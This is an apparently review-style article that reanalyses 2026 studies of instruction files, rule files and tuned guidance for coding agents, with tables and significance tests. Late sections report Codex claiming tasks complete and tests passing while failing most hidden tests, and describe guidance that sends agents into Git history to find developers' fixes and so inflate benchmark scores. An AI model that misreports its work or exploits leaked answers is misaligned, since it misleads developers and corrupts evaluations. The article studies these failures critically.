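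Much of the information in an instruction file may also be redundant. Eight of the 12 developer-written files in CTXBENCH include an overview of the code, as do at least 95% of the files generated by Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B-Coder. Gloaguen and colleagues found that neither kind of file meaningfully reduced the number of steps before an agent first opened or edited a file that the developers' fix had changed, which suggests that the overviews didn't help agents find the right files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an instruction file because it ran several commands to find the file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already put the text in its context.

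*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), however, provides some indirect evidence that guidance tuned for a particular repository helps agents find the right file. Agents with tuned guidance produced more usable changes, but each change was no more likely to be correct. The researchers suggested this explanation but didn't test it directly, which would require varying the guidance's description of the file layout.

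If model-generated files don't help because they are redundant, they should become more useful when the agent has nothing else to read. Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment deleting the projects' other documentation fits this prediction, and its result is the same in the February 2026 and current versions of their paper. Model-generated files did better than developer-written ones in that experiment, which makes sense if they largely summarize the deleted documents. But if the average gain of 2.7% means percentage points, it is only about 11 more successes in 414 attempts, which could be chance.

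Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, tested the same idea with descriptions of individual source files. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 11 bug reports and withheld the source file that needed fixing, so the model had to write the whole file. Over three attempts at each task, it passed an average of 8% of the tests with the bug report alone and 71% with a detailed description of the missing file added. The benefit disappeared when the agent could read the source. In the largest such experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 of 58 tasks with the bug report alone and 29 with a short description added (p = 0.22).

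The researchers also wrote three small programs whose intended behaviour appeared only in a description. One program controlled access to a system and applied the first rule that matched a request. Its description said that the rule with the highest priority should apply, and that a rule denying access should take precedence in a tie. The researchers asked Flash-lite, a less capable model, to add a function that followed the description. On each program, the model failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. When a description only restated code that the model could read, the model succeeded with or without it.

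Arman and Molybog designed these programs so that the code did not contain the answer. The result therefore shows that an agent can use missing information when given it, but not how often real projects have such gaps. Their larger experiments might also have missed a modest benefit. To check this, they gave an agent records of related past tasks, a method that other researchers had found helpful. The agent solved 15 of 29 tasks with the records and 14 without them. A difference of one task is weak evidence about whether the experiment was sensitive enough.

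### Failures that more facts would not fix

An agent can also have all the facts it needs and still write incorrect code. Khatri examined attempts that failed only one to four hidden tests, since these seemed most likely to have passed with one more piece of information. He describes such attempts at four tasks and attributes all the failures to a lack of implementation skill.

Three of the tasks came from opshin, the compiler. In one, the agent built the whole required optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it learned a rule from the code but applied the check incorrectly. The third required difficult reasoning about the types of values in a program. The fourth task, from firebase-admin-python, required code that refreshes an authentication token in advance, but the agent wrote code that responded only after a request had failed.

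The firebase failure may have come from missing information rather than a lack of skill. If the project always refreshes tokens in advance, an instruction file could include that rule, and the agent might then have chosen the right design. The project's actual AGENTS.md did not have that effect when Khatri reran the task, even though Codex's closest attempt without the file had failed only one test and passed 109. Khatri tested the files as the developers had written them, so his results don't show whether a file that supplied the missing fact would help.

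### Shorter runs on small pull requests

Lulla and colleagues measured how long Codex, running gpt-5.2-codex, took and how many tokens it used on 124 tasks, each attempted with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. Each task came from an accepted pull request in one of 10 repositories. They restored the code to its state before the pull request, and a language model wrote the task description from the developers' change. They do not report repeating any runs.

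The pull requests were small, with at most 100 changed lines in at most five files. The instruction files had to describe the project, its structure and its coding conventions, so the sample excludes files that contain only a few commands.

| Measure per task | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 98.57 seconds | 70.34 seconds | −28.64% |
| Mean time | 162.94 seconds | 129.91 seconds | −20.27% |
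| Median output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.58% |
| Mean output tokens | 5,745 | 4,591 | −20.08% |
| Median input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3.41% |
| Mean input tokens | 353,010 | 318,652 | −9.73% |

The reductions in time and output tokens were statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the changes in input tokens were not. The mean number of output tokens fell by more than twice as many tokens as the median, so Lulla and colleagues infer that most of the reduction in tokens came from a few runs that used very many. They suggest that the files spared agents from exploring the project, but they did not analyse the agents' actions to check.

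The study cannot show whether the agent did the same work in less time or finished sooner because it skipped necessary parts of the task. The researchers ran no hidden tests. They looked at 50 of the tasks and confirmed that the agent had made a real attempt at the change, which rules out empty or abandoned work but not incorrect or incomplete work.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The difference in task size is smaller than it first appears. The developers' fixes in CTXBENCH changed 119 lines on average, but the largest changed 1,973 and pulls the average up, so many of the tasks may fall within the limits that Lulla and colleagues set. An overview could save a larger share of the time on a small task, where finding the right file is more of the work. Neither study reports its results by the size of the change, so this is a guess.

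The choice of agent does not simply explain the difference either, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex. With GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model that Lulla and colleagues used, developer-written files increased steps by 12% and cost by 42%. In Khatri's experiment, Codex with GPT-5.5 made about 32 tool calls in every arm, and its time and output tokens varied by no more than 3.8%. The three studies used different versions of Codex, and found an increase (Gloaguen and colleagues), a decrease (Lulla and colleagues) and almost no change (Khatri).

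An agent that reads more but writes less may finish sooner and still cost more. Lulla and colleagues did not report costs, but their token counts allow a rough estimate. If output tokens cost eight times as much as new input tokens, and cached input tokens (those the provider has already processed) cost a tenth as much as new ones, the average cost would fall by about 14% with AGENTS.md. Using median token counts instead gives a fall of about 2%, although medians of separate counts do not combine exactly. Both estimates contrast with the 42% increase for GPT-5.2 on CTXBENCH. The studies also differ in token use, since reasoning tokens rose in one and output tokens fell in the other.

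Khatri suggests that the savings probably come from the mechanics of adding text to the prompt. But a longer prompt would normally increase token use, so that explanation does not account for the decrease Lulla and colleagues found.

A more plausible explanation is that some instructions create work while others prevent it. The deletion experiment showed that testing advice made runs more expensive. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a short project-specific command can lower the total cost by preventing failed exploration, even though the command takes up space in every session. The two studies may have sampled files with different mixes of instructions, but nobody has compared the files.

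In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) gives a small example of a file that prevented unnecessary work. She tested GitHub's Copilot CLI on two tasks in one repository, with five runs per arm, and does not name the model. The file had 12 lines and told the agent to limit its changes to the task. On one task, median time fell by 27%, cost by 24% and the size of the change by 26%, because the agent stopped adding unrequested defensive code. On the other, the median savings were 9 to 10%. In two of the five runs without the file, the agent wasted time re-exploring the repository or building the whole product unnecessarily, which did not happen in any run with the file.

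A single run per arm had given the opposite result on the second task, where the agent with the file appeared 44% slower and 41% more expensive. Two tasks are too few to establish a general saving, and the article's publisher, the Agentic AI Foundation, maintains the AGENTS.md format. But the reversal shows that time and cost measured from a single run can be very misleading.

Khatri found a similar saving with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6 on the opshin repository, whose AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, the agent ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run. The average fell to 2.44 when the file's text was always in the agent's context and to 1.67 when the text was available on demand. Average time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066 and 2,032 seconds, respectively. The agent ran more targeted tests instead.

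This evidence is exploratory, since Khatri looked for the pattern only after seeing the results. He had test counts for just four tasks, and the agent ran the full suite less often on three of them (p = 0.25). Time fell on four of five tasks (p = 0.125), but his two-sided test could not have produced a p-value below 0.05 even if time had fallen on all five. Codex showed no comparable saving. On firebase-admin-python, where the test suite is fast and there is little to warn the agent about, Claude Code took 82 seconds longer with the added text.

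## Which instructions help: random rules, prohibitions and tuned guidance

An instruction file mixes many kinds of advice, so an average effect near zero could hide some instructions that help and others that do harm. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) concluded that almost any set of rules improves an agent's work, regardless of content, and that prohibitions help while directives do harm. Its data support these claims only weakly. The evidence that guidance tuned to a particular repository helps is stronger, but it comes mostly from less capable models and may not carry over to other models.

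### Random rules and curated rules

Zhang and colleagues collected 679 rule files containing 25,532 rules from GitHub. They tested rules in more than 5,000 runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks, although *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found a few that mark correct repairs as failures.

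The researchers ran the agent three times on each task without rules and kept the 58 borderline tasks, where its results were mixed. The agent then attempted these tasks with no rules and with seven different rule files. In the table, "gained" means tasks the agent solved only with the file, and "lost" means tasks it solved only without one.

| Rules in the file | Success rate | Gained | Lost | p-value |
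|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | – | – |
| Random | 63.8% | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |
| Curated by experts | 63.8% | 14 | 6 | 0.115 |
| Popular | 60.3% | 18 | 12 | 0.361 |
| From the wrong domain | 58.6% | 15 | 10 | 0.424 |
| From the right domain | 56.9% | 11 | 7 | 0.481 |
| In shuffled order | 56.9% | 13 | 9 | 0.523 |
| In their original format | 56.9% | 15 | 11 | 0.556 |

The random rules gained 12 tasks and lost 4, so the estimated effect is (12 − 4)/58, or 13.8 percentage points. McNemar's test ignores the 42 tasks with the same outcome in both arms. If the rules had no effect, each of the other 16 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

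p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2) + C(16,3) + C(16,4)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 = 0.077

where C(16,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 16 tasks. The curated rules had the same net gain of eight tasks, but more tasks changed in both directions, so their p-value is higher.

None of the seven files produced a significant gain. Cochran's Q test, which compares all eight arms at once, gave p = 0.697, so the differences in the table are no larger than chance would normally produce. The average gain over the seven files is 9.6 points. Zhang and colleagues give the average as 14 points, but that is the largest gain.

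The researchers found that rules did not change the results on tasks the agent always solved or always failed. If the same held for the other 442 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the largest gain, eight more successes, would raise the overall success rate by only 1.6 points.

### The baseline moved by ten points

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number of rules from 0 to 50 and found no clear change in success. This time they ran the no-rule condition three times on the same 58 tasks, and the agent solved an average of 60.3%. That was 10.3 points higher than the 50.0% it solved in the first experiment with the same model and no rules.

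A swing of this size is unsurprising with borderline tasks. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 58 tasks, the standard deviation is about 6.6 points for its score in a single run and about 9.3 points for the difference between two runs. The researchers chose tasks with unpredictable outcomes, which made an effect easier to see but also made the scores noisier. Scores can drift on other kinds of task too. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, measured one set of instruction files twice on the same tasks and found a difference of 3.3 points (95% interval from 0 to 7.3).

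The conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. Compared with the no-rule score of 60.3% from three runs, random and curated rules score about 3.5 points higher, a difference of two tasks. Popular rules match the baseline, and the other four files score lower. The average success rate across all seven files is 59.6%, slightly below the baseline.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the baselines and attribute part of it to random variation between runs. They also accept that no single file had a significant effect. Their main evidence is a sign test, which gives the probability that all seven files would beat the baseline by luck. If each had an independent 50% chance of doing so, that probability would be (1/2)⁷, or 0.008.

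But the seven comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same run without rules. If that run was unlucky, every file would tend to look helpful. If all eight arms were equally effective, the no-rule arm would still finish last about one time in eight (0.125), ignoring ties, so the result is much weaker evidence than a probability of 0.008 would suggest.

### The priming explanation

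Zhang and colleagues suggest that random and curated rules did equally well because the presence of structured text about programming primes the model to work more carefully, and that the particular rules matter little. They cite earlier research in which models responded more to a prompt's format and framing than to its meaning. They advise developers to include rules without spending much effort on the wording.

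Random and curated rules would also perform equally well if neither had any effect, and the higher baseline makes that explanation at least as plausible as priming. The researchers propose, but have not run, a sharper test that compares a full rule file with a single sentence such as "follow best practices". If priming is the cause, the sentence should help about as much as the file.

Their later results also conflict with the idea that any rules will help. The agent solved 65.7% of 35 tasks with a file of 18 curated rules, and between 68.6% and 74.3% of the same tasks in five measurements without rules. The agent therefore solved one to three fewer tasks with the file.

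*Signal or Noise?* (2026) reports a more direct test on four models, using agent skills, which are reusable instructions that a harness can load for particular kinds of work. The researchers tested public web-development skills on 50 projects with 1,000 tasks, with an irrelevant skill of the same length as a control. The relevant skills lowered the share of tasks solved within two attempts by 1.3% to 4.2%. For some models, the irrelevant skill caused most of the same loss. For others, the added length had no effect, and the harm came from the relevant skill's content. If extra text generally made models more careful, the irrelevant skill should have helped. The models and tasks differ from those in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, so priming could still occur with Opus 4.6 on bug fixes.

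### Removing one rule at a time

The case for prohibitions comes from an experiment on the 35 tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote a file of 18 common rules and removed one rule at a time. They classed a rule as helpful if success fell by more than 5 points without it, and as harmful if success rose by more than 5 points.

| Rule | Estimated effect of including it | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | +20.0 points | 0.016 |
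| Do not install new dependencies | +8.6 points | 0.508 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | +5.7 points | 0.688 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | −8.6 points | 0.508 |
| Handle edge cases | −11.4 points | 0.289 |
| Read existing test files | −14.3 points | 0.227 |
| Follow the existing code style | −14.3 points | 0.180 |

All three helpful rules are prohibitions, and all four harmful rules are directives. The researchers call this contrast rule polarity and conclude that a capable agent needs to know what to avoid more than how to program. Each of the other 11 rules changed the result by at most one task.

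If the file's five prohibitions were scattered at random among the 18 effects, this exact split would occur about once in 156 times. But the result depends heavily on the 5-point cutoff, which a difference of two tasks (5.7 points) is enough to cross. The no-rule score on these tasks varied by the same amount across its five measurements. With a 10-point cutoff, one helpful rule and three harmful ones remain, and that split would occur by chance about once in nine times. A rank test on all 18 effects gives a p-value of roughly 0.13.

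Only the rule against unrelated refactoring had a statistically significant effect by itself (p = 0.016). Without it, the agent failed seven tasks that it had solved with the rule, and it solved no new ones. This effect is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 18 rules tested, which requires p to be below 0.0028. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the overall pattern, not any single rule, as their main finding.

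Whether a rule counts as a directive or a prohibition also depends on its wording. "Preserve backward compatibility" counts as a directive, but "do not break backward compatibility" would mean the same thing and count as a prohibition. The researchers placed this rule in their safety category along with the five prohibitions. It was one of their harmful rules, so if they had phrased it negatively, the harmful rules would have included a prohibition.

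The subject of the rules may matter more than their form. All three helpful rules limit the scope of the change, and SWE-bench mostly rewards small repairs. The file also contained a directive with a similar aim, "make minimal, targeted changes", whose estimated effect was only 2.9 points. This low estimate doesn't establish that the negative form works better, because the rules overlap. When the researchers removed the directive, the agent still had two prohibitions that required much the same behaviour. To test the effect of form properly, researchers would need to write each rule as both a directive and a prohibition and try the two versions separately.

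Two more experiments give the idea little support. One compared files that each contained ten rules of a single type on the 58 tasks. The agent solved 63.8% with rules about tools and process, 60.3% with safety rules, 56.9% with style rules and 53.4% with architecture rules. Safety rules, which include most of the prohibitions, came second, and the overall test found no significant difference (p = 0.549).

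In the other experiment, the researchers tested each of the 18 rules alone on 17 tasks that the agent had solved reliably. Fourteen rules made the agent fail at least two of these tasks. The worst rules made it fail four, and they included the prohibition on new dependencies, which had looked helpful in the removal experiment.

Most of these failures could be due to chance. When the agent repeated the 17 tasks without any rules, it solved 15 (88.2%) and failed two. At that failure rate, about 11 of 18 harmless rules would appear to break two or more tasks, and about two would appear to break four or more. Zhang and colleagues call this experiment suggestive for the same reason.

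Tasks selected for past success tend to score lower on the next attempt because some of the earlier successes were lucky, an effect called regression to the mean. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, showed a related problem in SkillsBench, a benchmark for agent skills. A strategy that decided whether to apply a skill based on the task's score without it appeared to improve results by 2 to 3 points. When they shuffled the labels to remove any real effect of the skills, the strategy still appeared to gain 4 to 7 points.

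Zhang and colleagues noticed that the supposed harm from single rules did not accumulate when they combined all 18. They suggest that the rules' distortions partly cancel each other out. A simpler explanation is that most of the rules had no effect.

### The theory behind rule polarity

Zhang and colleagues interpret the results through potential-based reward shaping, an idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying to collect as much reward as possible. A designer may add bonuses for partial progress to speed up learning. A badly chosen bonus can backfire, since the program may repeat whatever earns it and never finish the task. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that one form of bonus avoids the problem:

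F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, Φ is a score for how promising a situation is, and γ is the discount applied to future rewards. A penalty for leaving a promising situation balances any bonus for entering it, so the program gains nothing by going in circles and its best strategy does not change.

The instruction "read the test files" may be unhelpful because it adds an activity to every task, whether or not the task needs it, whereas "do not refactor unrelated code" affects the agent only when it is about to make that mistake.

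The analogy is loose, since an instruction file changes the model's context and provides no reward. The researchers used it to make three predictions. The results partly supported the one about polarity. Another was that performance would drop suddenly as the number of rules grew, but the researchers found no such drop.

The third prediction was that the effects of two rules would add together. Zhang and colleagues tested five pairs, and three came within 10 points of the predicted success rate. In one of the other pairs, one rule alone lowered success from 71.4% to 54.3%, and the other lowered it to 65.7%. The predicted rate with both rules was 48.6%, but the actual rate was 71.4%, the same as with neither rule. The error was 22.9 points, or eight of the 35 tasks. The researchers call the theory a metaphor that helped them generate predictions.

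They also expect prohibitions to stay useful as models improve, because training can teach a model to write clear code but not that a particular company forbids new dependencies. This is a good reason to write down local restrictions, but it applies equally to local directives, such as an unusual command for running the tests.

All their results come from one model and one harness fixing bugs in Python projects. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and estimate that their tests could detect only effects of about 15 points or more. They ask for replication with other agents and kinds of task. They are less cautious in their practical advice, telling developers that even random rules help and that up to 50 rules are safe.

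### Tuning guidance on practice problems

A different approach is to look for an agent's mistakes in a particular repository and write instructions that address them. Shepard and Albrecht developed a method for this in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, to both write the guidance and do the coding.

The process starts from what they call a static knowledge base. A program reads the repository and records its main modules, its entry points and which files import which others. A language model turns this into a short summary and adds general advice, such as to reproduce a failure before editing. The method then revises the text in up to five rounds:

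1. The model invents ten bug-fix problems, called probes, that cover different parts of the repository.
2. For each probe, it writes a solution in a single reply, using the current guidance. It cannot run commands or tests.
3. The model judges each solution against the behaviour that the probe called for and proposes changes to the guidance where the solution falls short.
4. It reviews the results from all ten probes and proposes a combined set of changes. An ordinary program removes duplicates, applies at most five changes and keeps the text under 3,000 characters.

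Each round takes about 22 calls to the model. The process stops early if the guidance stays the same for two rounds.

The original guidance for Django, a web framework, included "Run the smallest relevant test first". The tuned version listed particular test classes and the files to trace when working on inherited database tables. Of the 104 lines added across 12 repositories, 47% described a way of working, 30% named specific files or relationships in the code, and 23% set standards for the finished change or for reporting test results.

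The researchers tested the agent on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 200 steps per task, and repeated the whole experiment four times.

| Trial | No guidance | Static knowledge base | Tuned guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% | 27.4% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 27.8% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| 3 | 24.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% |
| 4 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 34.6% |
| Mean | 25.5% | 28.3% | 33.0% |

Tuned guidance came first in every trial. Its advantage over each alternative had p < 0.001 in a statistical model that combined all 6,000 attempts. A more cautious calculation, which treats each trial as one measurement, estimates a gain of 7.5 points over no guidance, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 13 points. The interval for the gain over the static knowledge base runs from almost zero to about 9 points.

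The paper reports a significant advantage over the static knowledge base in each of the four trials, but the result for the second trial is an error. The two arms solved 153 and 151 tasks in that trial, and a difference of two tasks cannot be significant in a paired test. The error does not affect the average gain.

Most of the gain came from the agent more often producing a change that the benchmark could test, which it did for 56.2% of tasks with tuned guidance and 41.7% with none. An agent that reached the step limit without a change had one last chance to write one in a single reply, which almost never worked. Tuned guidance reduced these last attempts from 25.6% of tasks to 14.8%. The benefit may therefore be smaller for a stronger agent that nearly always finishes with a testable change. The researchers limited the model to about 16,000 tokens of context, far less than it can handle,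 which probably made it harder for the agent to keep track of a long task.

The four trials used the same tuned file for each repository, so the experiment does not show how much the results would vary if the researchers ran the tuning again and got different probes. The tuned files were also 63% longer on average than the static ones, and Shepard and Albrecht did not control for length.

The model judges its own solutions to the probes without running them, so it may also correct mistakes that the coding agent would not make. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) describes this problem in automatic optimisers that edit the software around an agent. In a game-playing test, an optimiser added safeguards against failures that had never happened, particularly when its instructions implied that there were failures to fix.

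The results don't fit easily with a general preference for prohibitions. The tuned files were mostly instructions to reproduce the bug, trace the code and run particular tests, yet they raised success more reliably than any rule file that Zhang and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that a small model doesn't take these steps unprompted and Opus 4.6 does. The tuned files may also have helped because they included information about the project, such as the name of the right test file, which a generic rule like "handle edge cases" lacks.

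Detailed guidance also helps only if the agent has enough steps. In a single trial with a limit of 50 steps, the agent solved 23.4% of tasks with tuned guidance, 27.6% with none and 29.8% with the static knowledge base. The researchers think the agent with tuned guidance ran out of steps while it was still reproducing and tracing the bug.

The method also didn't work for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, a model of similar size. In one trial, it solved 28.4% of tasks with no guidance and 27.0% with guidance it had tuned for itself. It solved only 13.2% with the guidance tuned for Qwen.

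### Whether tuning could leak the answers

Tuned guidance could raise scores unfairly if it contained information about the benchmark's solutions. Shepard and Albrecht created their probes separately and used no benchmark tasks during tuning, which rules out the most obvious form of leakage.

A less obvious risk is that the guidance may have contained clues to the fixes. The researchers built all the guidance for a repository from one commit (a saved version of the project) and applied it to every task, regardless of the task's date. If a task's bug was fixed before that commit, the code used for tuning already contained the fix, so the guidance could name a function or test that did not exist when users reported the bug. The static knowledge base came from the same commit, so this problem affects its comparison with the tuned guidance less than the comparison with no guidance. But tuning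 adds more specific details, which creates more chances to include such a clue.

Guidance can also get worse when it is tuned on old versions of a project's code. In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) first tuned guidance on tasks from many points in a project's history. The resulting instructions described folders and functions that no longer existed, and the agent failed tasks because it followed them. The researchers solved the problem by recreating old bugs in a single recent version of the code.

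Shepard and Albrecht also cannot rule out that Qwen saw SWE-bench during training. All three arms used the same model, but a prompt that names the right part of the code might help it recall a solution it would not otherwise produce. Shepard and Albrecht looked at 31 tasks that the agent solved in at least three of four trials with tuned guidance but not with either alternative. These tasks came from nine of the 12 repositories and were not unusually old or from unusually popular issues, which is mildly reassuring because the model might be more likely to remember old or popular ones. Better evidence would come from tasks newer than the model's training data, with guidance built from the code as it stood before each fix.

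Guidance can also direct an agent to answers left in the test environment. The public version of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, included later project history, so an agent could find the developers' fix with an ordinary Git command. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, an instruction to inspect the Git history raised the scores of two Qwen models by 17% and 21% compared with a version of the benchmark without that later history. Tuning guidance for higher scores could produce the same instruction. Kozyrev and colleagues removed the history before each run to prevent this.

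### Other tests of tuned guidance

In *SkillForge*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained an agent on invented problems, but with real tests. They had a model rewrite parts of a repository without seeing the original code, kept the rewrites that made tests fail, and asked an agent to fix them. A model then turned the agent's attempts into notes about particular files, and the harness supplied the relevant notes when the agent opened one of those files on a later task. The notes raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 5.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.6 points for GPT-5-mini, and on SWE-bench Pro by 5.8 and 4.1 points. These gains are close to the gain from probe-and-refine tuning, but they come from notes supplied during the task, not from an instruction file loaded at the start.

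Results with Claude Code are less clear. Kozyrev and colleagues used two automatic optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt, to write guidance for three Kotlin projects, with Sonnet 4.6 as the coding model. They tested each document on 20 to 26 tasks that the optimiser had not used. GEPA's guidance raised scores by an average of 4.9 points, and SkillOpt's raised them by 0.1.

Both gains are in a score that compares each run with a run of the same task without guidance, not in the success rate. A run that solves the task beats one that doesn't, and if neither wins on correctness, a cleaner or shorter run can earn some credit. The researchers could not distinguish either gain from the agent's normal variation. Each attempt cost an average of $0.84 and the whole study about $2,000, so collecting enough runs to settle the question would be expensive.

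A maintainer of one of the projects found knowledge in both documents that usually comes only from working on the code, along with general advice the agent did not need. This suggests that the optimisers had found real information about the project. The agent also finished two open issues in less than half the time with either document, but two issues are too few to measure the time saved.

Guidance probably helps less when the model would do the same thing without it. In its developers' tests, gskill, another tuning method, raised success for GPT-5 mini in a simple harness from 55% to 82% on one repository and from 24% to 93% on another. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved 100% of the first repository's tasks without guidance, and guidance raised its success on the second from 94.8% to 100%. The tasks were small artificial bugs, which left the stronger agent almost no room to improve.

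Giampieri found a similar contrast on tasks designed to test a project's unusual conventions, such as reading the current time only through the project's own clock module. One set of tuned instructions raised the pass rate by 66.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but by only 5.6 points for Claude Sonnet 5 (95% interval from −2.8 to 13.9). Sonnet 5 followed most of the conventions without instructions. Across the whole study, tuned instructions barely changed Haiku's success rate on ordinary bugs, lowering it by 0.8 points.

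### Categories of instruction

In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) compared five categories of content: an overview of the repository, descriptions of its functions, details of the implementation, testing information, and steps for rebuilding the project. They tested all 31 combinations of one or more categories on five small Python libraries.

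For each combination, a model with access to a library wrote an AGENTS.md. The same model then had to recreate the whole library in a folder that contained only that file. The researchers used Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness and ran the original human-written tests on the 310 resulting libraries.

Most of the code compiled (88.4% for Gemma 4 and 98.1% for GPT-5.4), but none of Gemma 4's libraries and only about 13% of GPT-5.4's passed all the tests. Each category appeared in the files for 80 of GPT-5.4's libraries. The table shows, for each category, how many of those 80 passed every test.

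| Category included in the file | Libraries that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Steps for rebuilding the project | 13 of 80 (16.25%) |
| Testing information | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Descriptions of functions | 9 of 80 (11.25%) |
| Overview of the repository | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Details of the implementation | 5 of 80 (6.25%) |

Most files combined categories, so the same library can count in several rows. Rebuilding steps ranked first by a margin of only three libraries. For Gemma 4, function descriptions had the highest rate of partial success, by a margin of one library. The best results came from files with one, two or three categories, so including every category did not help.

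Implementation details had the least encouraging result. When the file included these details, five of GPT-5.4's 80 libraries passed every test, compared with about 15 of 75 when it did not. But each combination was run only once per library, and if one library was much easier than the others, it could account for many of the successes. The models also sometimes included information from categories the researchers had not requested, which makes the comparison less clear. Polandra and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

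The task was also very different from normal use of an instruction file. The agent had no existing code to read, so the file had to serve as the complete specification.

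## Cases where added instructions made results worse

An agent can also do worse work because it follows an instruction that conflicts with the task or is out of date. In the experiments below, researchers could trace failures to particular rules. Zhang and colleagues could not do this in their removal experiment, where chance could explain the apparent harm from four directives.

### A rule that conflicts with the task

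Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested four coding agents on 20 small web applications built for the study. The applications handle payments, claims, scheduling and access control, and each has about 60 to 125 lines of code in its main file. Each task has three steps, each building on the code from the one before. Dhuri wrote the hidden tests before any run, and deposited the hypotheses and analysis code in an online archive the day before the main run. This pre-registration prevents a researcher from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results.

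The agents worked with no instruction file, a 278-word rules file, or a 280-word neutral file. Dhuri wrote the rules, which cover things like exact arithmetic for money, secure password storage and safe database queries. Claude Code attempted all 20 tasks and the other agents about 12 each, with one run per task under each condition. The table shows the average percentage of hidden tests that passed after the last step, so partly solved tasks earn partial credit.

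| Agent and model | No file | Rules file | Neutral file | Change with rules file (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 95.0 | −1.4 (−5.8 to 2.1) |
| Codex CLI, GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0 | 67.7 | 100.0 | −31.2 (−53.2 to −11.3) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 0.0 (no task changed) |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.9 | −2.4 (−7.1 to 0.0) |
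| All four | 98.2 | 90.9 | 97.0 | −7.7 (−13.4 to −2.6) |

The last column compares only tasks that an agent completed in both arms, so it can differ from the gap between the averages. An older preview model appears in more than half of the steps in Gemini CLI's logs, and OpenCode did not record which DeepSeek model it used.

With the rules file, Codex CLI lost almost a third of its score. The other three agents' scores each changed by less than 2.5 points, and their average loss was 1.3 points (95% interval from a loss of 3.9 to a gain of 0.6). Dhuri had predicted that the file would lower scores by no more than 5 points. The interval for all four agents includes losses above and below 5 points, so the registered verdict was inconclusive.

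Codex's loss came from a rule about idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a unique code attached to a request so that the server can detect repeats. For example, if a shopping app sends a payment request and loses its connection before the reply arrives, it can resend the request with the same key, and the server will not charge the customer twice.

The rules file required an idempotency key for any request handler "that can be retried", and listed payment calls as one example. It also required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. These instructions conflict when a task describes a route (an address to which programs send requests) without mentioning a key. Programs can retry almost any request, so an agent that reads the rule strictly would add a key anyway. When a requirement was ambiguous, the agent was supposed to choose the strictest reading consistent with the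 task, but not to add anything outside the task's scope.

One task, for example, called for a route that issues API keys, the codes programs use to identify themselves. Codex built the route but required requests to include an extra field, the `Idempotency-Key` header. Dhuri's hidden tests followed the task description and never sent that header, so only one of the three tests for that step passed.

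Codex lost points on six of its 12 tasks, and it mentioned the added requirement in its messages on all six. It scored 100% with the neutral file, so the presence or length of a file does not explain the loss. The other three agents generally followed the task description and left out the added requirement.

The rules file had no visible benefit to offset this loss. Dhuri's automatic checks for eight kinds of bug produced 31 warnings across the three arms. All were false alarms, so the agents had made no errors of these kinds for the rules to prevent. Codex used about 9% more tokens per task with the rules file than with the neutral one, an increase of about 24,000 (95% interval from 6,000 to 42,000).

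### Reports of success on failed work

In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. No agent did this on these tasks when given no file or the neutral file.

The reports were accurate about the tests Codex had written itself. Its code and tests presumably relied on the same reading of the rule, so the tests could not reveal the problem. The messages mentioned the new header, but not that it went beyond the task. A developer who checked only whether the tests passed would have accepted the change.

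The 11 steps come from four tasks, so they are not 11 separate mistakes. In each task, Codex added the requirement in the first step and carried it into the next two. In the one remaining step, Codex said that its tests passed but did not claim to have finished.

Across the three arms, Codex claimed to have finished in 74 of 108 steps and Claude Code in 18 of 180, so Claude Code had fewer chances to make a false claim. Dhuri found two more false claims in separate tests of security boundaries, but those tests had too few runs to support a conclusion. Codex made one of the two with the neutral file, so conflicting rules are not the only cause of false claims.

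### How much the Codex result shows

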